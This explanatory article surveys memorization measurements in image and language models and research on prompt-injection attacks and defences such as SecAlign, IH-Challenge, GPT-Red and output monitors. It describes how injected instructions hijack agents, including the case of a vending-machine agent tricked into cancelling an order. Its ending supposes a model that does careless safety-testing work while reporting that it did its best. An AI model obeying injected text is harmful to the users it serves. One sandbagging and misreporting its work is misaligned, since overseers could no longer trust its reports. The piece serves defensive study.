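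The individual bounds are more convincing as a ranking. In a test with negligible noise, a real attack perfectly rebuilt the images with the lowest bounds and failed on those with the highest. The reconstruction error for some images fell below their bounds, probably because the attack was biased. On CIFAR-10, the most exposed images were unusual ones that even people find hard to classify. An operator could use the ranking to find the people most at risk, but would have to keep it secret because the scores depend on private data.

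### Comparing two models

When no useful bound on leakage exists, researchers have to measure it. This is difficult because a model can correctly predict something about a training example without having memorized it. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, including Guo, 2023) addresses this problem in self-supervised image models, which learn without labels by giving similar internal representations to different parts of the same picture. Such a model may learn that water often appears with waterbirds, which is useful, or it may memorize that one particular patch of water appeared with one particular black swan.

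The test separates these by comparing two models:

1. Divide ImageNet photographs into two training sets, A and B, and a third set that the attacker can use.
2. Train one model on A and another on B in the same way.
3. Take a picture from A and cut out a piece of background that does not show the main object.
4. With each model, find the pictures in the third set whose representations are closest to that of the background, and let their labels vote on what the object is.

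If both models lead to the right answer, the object can probably be inferred from the background. If only the model trained on A does, it has probably memorized the picture, though it can also succeed by chance. The model trained on B gives an estimate of how often that happens, because it wasn't trained on these pictures. For fewer than 5% of them, it was the only model to succeed. For more than 15%, only the model trained on A succeeded when the training method was VICReg, a popular choice. Subtracting the 5% for chance leaves at least 10% of the training set memorized.

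The attacker can also tell which guesses to trust. Among the 1% of pictures with the most decisive votes, nearly 95% of the guessed labels were right. Some representations even distinguished European from American badgers, which share one ImageNet label.

The gap between training and test accuracy, a standard check for overfitting, did not reveal this memorization. It changed by only a few points as training went from 250 to 1,000 passes through the data, while the difference in accuracy between the two models on their most confident fifth of guesses grew from under 10 percentage points to over 30. Memorization was about the same with 100,000 pictures as with 500,000. Adjusting one setting in VICReg's training objective reduced it considerably with little loss of accuracy.

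The 10% covers only one kind of leak, the identity of an object, and applies only when the attacker already has the background. Other details may leak from other pictures. The test also requires a second model trained on separate data, which would be very expensive for the largest models.

### How much a language model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization in bits. A model that predicts a text well can compress it, since a text to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. The paper defines memorization as the number of bits a trained model saves beyond what a good general model of the data would save. This baseline is needed because a language model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have calculated the answer rather than memorized it.

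They trained models on random strings to rule out general knowledge. Each string had 64 tokens, the units a language model reads, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore carries 11 bits of information, and a string carries 704. If a trained model gives each token in a string a probability of ½, the string can be encoded in 64 bits using the model, so the model holds the other 640.

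"How much do language models memorize?" measures capacity by training small GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of random strings until the total number of bits memorized stops rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 35,000 complete strings. Across models, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, and the paper's overall estimate is about 3.6. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would hold 3.6 billion bits, or 0.45 gigabytes, but this is an extrapolation, because the largest model in this experiment had about 20 million parameters. The measurements are also lower limits, since training may not find the weights that store the most.

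Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6-bit estimate with an earlier one of about 2 bits per parameter, which was based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and another family of transformers, and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. So 3.6 bits should not be treated as a constant for all language models.

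Total capacity also doesn't show whether someone can extract a particular record. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token on average. But a ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so the model has room for hundreds of millions of them, and it is impossible to tell from the average which ones, if any, it holds.

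An attacker may be able to tell that a passage was in the training data without being able to extract it from the model. In some experiments on ordinary text by Guo and his coauthors, membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet they could not extract any training passage by giving the model its opening. With enough training data, the model completed passages it had never seen about as often as those it had trained on, so successful completions were no longer evidence of memorization. The researchers had first removed duplicates from the data, so the result is less reassuring for real training sets that contain many copies of the same text.

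They also fitted a formula that uses a model's capacity and the size of its training set to predict how well membership inference will work. For a model trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as modern ones are, it predicts a score no better than guessing. The formula was only roughly right in tests on larger models. In one case it predicted a score of 0.75, and the actual score was 0.66. It describes a simple attack on an average record, so it offers little assurance to someone whose data are unusual or appear many times.

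## How to train and test language models against malicious instructions

An assistant can also give away private data that it never memorized, because it can open files, read email and send messages, and an attacker may trick it into doing so. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a model's input so that they override those of the developer or user. OpenAI gives the example of an AI maths tutor whose developer has told it to help pupils without revealing answers. If a pupil asks for the answer and gets it, the pupil has carried out a direct injection. If the request is in a web page that the tutor reads while helping, the injection is indirect, and the pupil may never know about it.

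Indirect injection is the main worry with agents, systems in which a language model uses tools such as a browser or a mailbox. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and it has learned in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

### Training on pairs of answers

*SecAlign* (2024), a defence that Guo helped develop, trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's instruction over answers that follow an instruction inserted into the data. Its developers start with ordinary training examples, each with an instruction and some data, and insert an instruction from one example into the data of another. In an example from *Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, which consist of the word "omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette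 recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, because the preferred answer is always the one that follows the user's instruction.

Training then minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p ÷ p₀) − log(q ÷ q₀)]).

Here p and q are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, p₀ and q₀ are their values before training, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Before training, p/p₀ and q/q₀ are both 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the recipe and halving that of the yoga answer makes the bracketed term log 4 and lowers the loss to about 0.22.

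For Meta SecAlign, Chen, Guo and their co-authors applied an improved version of this training to Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and released both. They gave untrusted data its own type of message. They also found that the older training method had taught the larger model to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's own, because the inserted instruction had usually come at the end of the data. That model completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs for agents. Moving about half of the insertions to the start of the data raised this to 84.5%.

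The defended model did very well against fixed attacks. Injections succeeded in 1.9% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model, and in 6.4% of cases in SEP, a test of simple instructions, compared with 99.7%. None succeeded in WASP, a test of web browsing, but only 2.4% had succeeded there against the undefended model.

### Stronger attacks on the same defence

The original SecAlign had also reduced the success of GCG, a standard automated attack, to almost zero. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) found in *May I have your Attention?* that this was weak evidence of security, because GCG, which uses gradients to choose which words to try, did no better on these models than a search that chose words at random. They designed an attack around the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. It succeeded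 in 57% of cases on a Llama model trained with SecAlign and 75% on a Mistral model.

Their attacker has the model's weights and knows the whole prompt, which they admit is often unrealistic. But they found that the attack's success rate on the Llama model rose from 20% to 72.5% as the attacker's extra text grew from 20 tokens to 35, and a web page can hold far more text than that.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Meta SecAlign, an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded in 96% of AgentDojo cases, compared with about 2% for the fixed attacks.

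Outsiders had broken Guo's image defences, but Guo himself helped attack Meta SecAlign. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write injections, rewarding it whenever the target carried out the attacker's request. On 100 cases from InjecAgent, another set of agent tasks, the attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against the smaller Meta SecAlign model, 99% against the larger one, 98% against GPT-4o, 77% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% against GPT-5. Wen and colleagues write that they reached at least 80% on every target, but their results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are lower.

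The attacker's training settings imply roughly 99,000 trial attacks in one run (310 goals, eight attempts at each, 40 passes). A company could notice these attacks on its own service, but not on a model that anyone can download. The attacker that reached 99% on the larger Meta SecAlign had trained only on the smaller one and an undefended Llama model. But attackers trained only on other models succeeded against GPT-5 at most 1% of the time. The trained attacker in *Learning to Inject* (2026) had much less access and used fewer queries, yet it still succeeded in 21.88% of cases against the larger Meta SecAlign.

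An attack can succeed without being tuned to a defence if the defence's training covered nothing like it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares injections that call for immediate action with ones that tell the agent to wait for an ordinary event later in the conversation. Meta SecAlign's training reduced the success rate of immediate injections from 18.7% to 0%, but that of delayed ones only from 27.5% to 11.8%. Every remaining success came at the later turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues explain that by then the instruction is part of the conversation's history, and the newest message is a harmless one from the user. Training on delayed injections reduced their success rate only to 9.6%.

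### Ranking the sources of instructions

Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks fails for language models, as it did for image models, where lasting gains came from searching for new attacks during training. IH-Challenge, an OpenAI training dataset with Guo as one of three equal first authors, uses that approach. "IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions by trust to settle conflicts between them. OpenAI's order, from most to least trusted, is system, developer, user, tool. System messages come from the company that provides the model, and tool messages contain whatever a program returns, such as search results or the contents of a file.

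Guo and colleagues define the policy by narrowing down the set of acceptable answers. Start with every possible answer, B₀, and go through the roles from most to least trusted. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that role i would accept, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose a developer requires every answer to be in JSON, a format for structured data. The model can include the word "kiwi" if a user asks for it, because an answer can satisfy both instructions, but it still answers in JSON if the user asks for plain prose.

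This rule is looser than SecAlign's, since it lets a model answer the yoga question after giving the omelette recipe. SecAlign trains a model to ignore all instructions in the data. A developer who wants that stricter policy has to state it in a message that outranks the data.

The training tasks are deliberately easy, because failure on a hard task might mean only that the model could not do it. One task is to include a certain word, and another is to keep a PIN secret. Each task comes with a short program that checks the answer, because the model in training might learn to exploit the mistakes of a language model used as the judge.

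Each task leaves a gap for a message from a less trusted source, and a second language model writes an attack to fill it. This attacker tries a message on the current version of the model, sees whether the program marked the answer as a failure, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model then trains on the final message. The attacker never changes, but its attacks become harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

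A model could score well on most of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent such overrefusal, some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the model did worse on tests for overrefusal, where its average score fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

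They trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on the full set. Robustness, the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests, several of which used kinds of conversation that were not in the training data. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but chat quality fell slightly. The model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 dropped from 71% to 66%, and a measure of whether users like its style dropped from 0.46 to 0.40. The model handled conflicts between system and developer messages no better than before, at 86%.

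### A perfect score and the people who beat it

The model's score on OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people in the United States, who revised their attempts as they attacked the model on the kinds of task in IH-Challenge. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type.

| Model under attack | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a successful attack | Success per attempt |
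|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training made the model much harder to attack. Human attackers made more attempts but succeeded on a third as many tasks. They still succeeded on about one in nine, even though they had no special access and the model had trained on these types of task. The perfect score on fixed injections does not contradict this result, because it came from a different kind of task. Only the human test measured what happens when attackers can respond to the model.

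Guo and colleagues also reversed the reward to train an attacker against a fixed defending model. The attacker started as a version of GPT-5 without its safety training. It rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate kept climbing throughout the run. The success rate in such a test therefore depends heavily on how long the attacker trained, and a low figure early in this run would have made the defending model look more secure than it was.

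### Training attacker and defender together

IH-Challenge trained first a defender and then an attacker, each against an opponent that did not change. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained both at once, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. Guo contributed to this work but is not one of its six lead authors.

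In a typical round, the attacker may change one tool result or a few unprotected files, and it can test attacks on the defender before submitting one. The attacker is rewarded if its attack works and stays within the rules. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it cannot earn the reward by refusing to do anything. In early runs with a single defender, attackers relied on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders at once, which pushed the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses.

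OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Access to the target explains part of the gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it could submit only one attack without testing it, and did considerably better when it could query the target first. Outside the laboratory, GPT-Red got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

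OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeded at that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 1,400 attempts.

GPT-Red supplied both the training data and the attacks in this test. It could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had been trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. The 0.05% figure therefore doesn't show how well a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would do, and the rising success rate in the IH-Challenge experiment is a reason to expect GPT-5.6 to fail more often against one.

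Results on unfamiliar material were mixed. GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of indirect injection attempts in scenarios kept out of training. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote for an earlier competition. But on sets that included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole areas of work left out of training, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of those failures come from scoring errors. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

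### Limiting what an agent can do

Other researchers argue that security should not depend on the model's behaviour at all. Training makes a bad action less likely, but an attacker needs to succeed only once. An ordinary program can block an agent from sending money while it reads strangers' email, however persuasive the email is. Chen and colleagues call such measures system-level defences, which aim to keep an application secure even if its model is vulnerable.

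Meta SecAlign supports this view, since its near-zero attack success rates did not hold up against the first determined attackers. But an assistant that answers email has to be able to send it, and every extra restriction or request for approval makes the assistant less useful. Some injections also work without any forbidden action. Chen and colleagues mention that dozens of scientific papers contained hidden text asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. To follow that instruction, the AI only has to write a review, which is what the user wants it to do.

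The usual response is to combine layers of defense. Guo and colleagues tested an output monitor, a second copy of the trained model that reads the conversation and judges whether the answer respected the hierarchy. With the monitor, the paid attackers succeeded on 19 of 268 tasks (7.1%), compared with 31 of 265 (11.7%) without it, and the trained attacker improved much more slowly. The human result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the counts are small and people made fewer attempts per task against the monitored version.

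On fixed tests, extra safeguards around the trained model typically added little robustness and reduced capability by more, and some reduced both. A developer relying on those tests would probably have left out the monitor.

Layered defenses help most when they fail on different attacks. Szczepaniak and colleagues found this with Meta SecAlign and two filters retrained to spot delayed injections. The filters let 7.5% and 8.1% of delayed injections succeed, somewhat fewer than Meta SecAlign did, but they let through 12.9% and 8.0% of immediate ones, all of which Meta SecAlign stopped. None of these attacks was adapted to the filters, though. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tried, even several in combination, and consider filters useful mainly against unsophisticated attackers.

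A monitor or filter is also a trained model, so adding one does not fully remove the need for hard limits. It makes sense to use ordinary code to block or delay actions that would do serious damage, such as large payments and deletions, and to rely on training and monitoring where no such rule is possible.

### Failures without an attacker

All of these methods address failures caused by someone else's instructions, but a model could also fail when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a company asks a model to test a safety measure, and the model does careless work but reports that it did its best. A ranking of instruction sources would not prevent this, because it only settles conflicts between instructions, and there is no conflict here. The programs that check answers in IH-Challenge would not catch it either. They can check whether an answer contains a required word or keeps a PIN secret,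 but not whether the model worked as well as it could.
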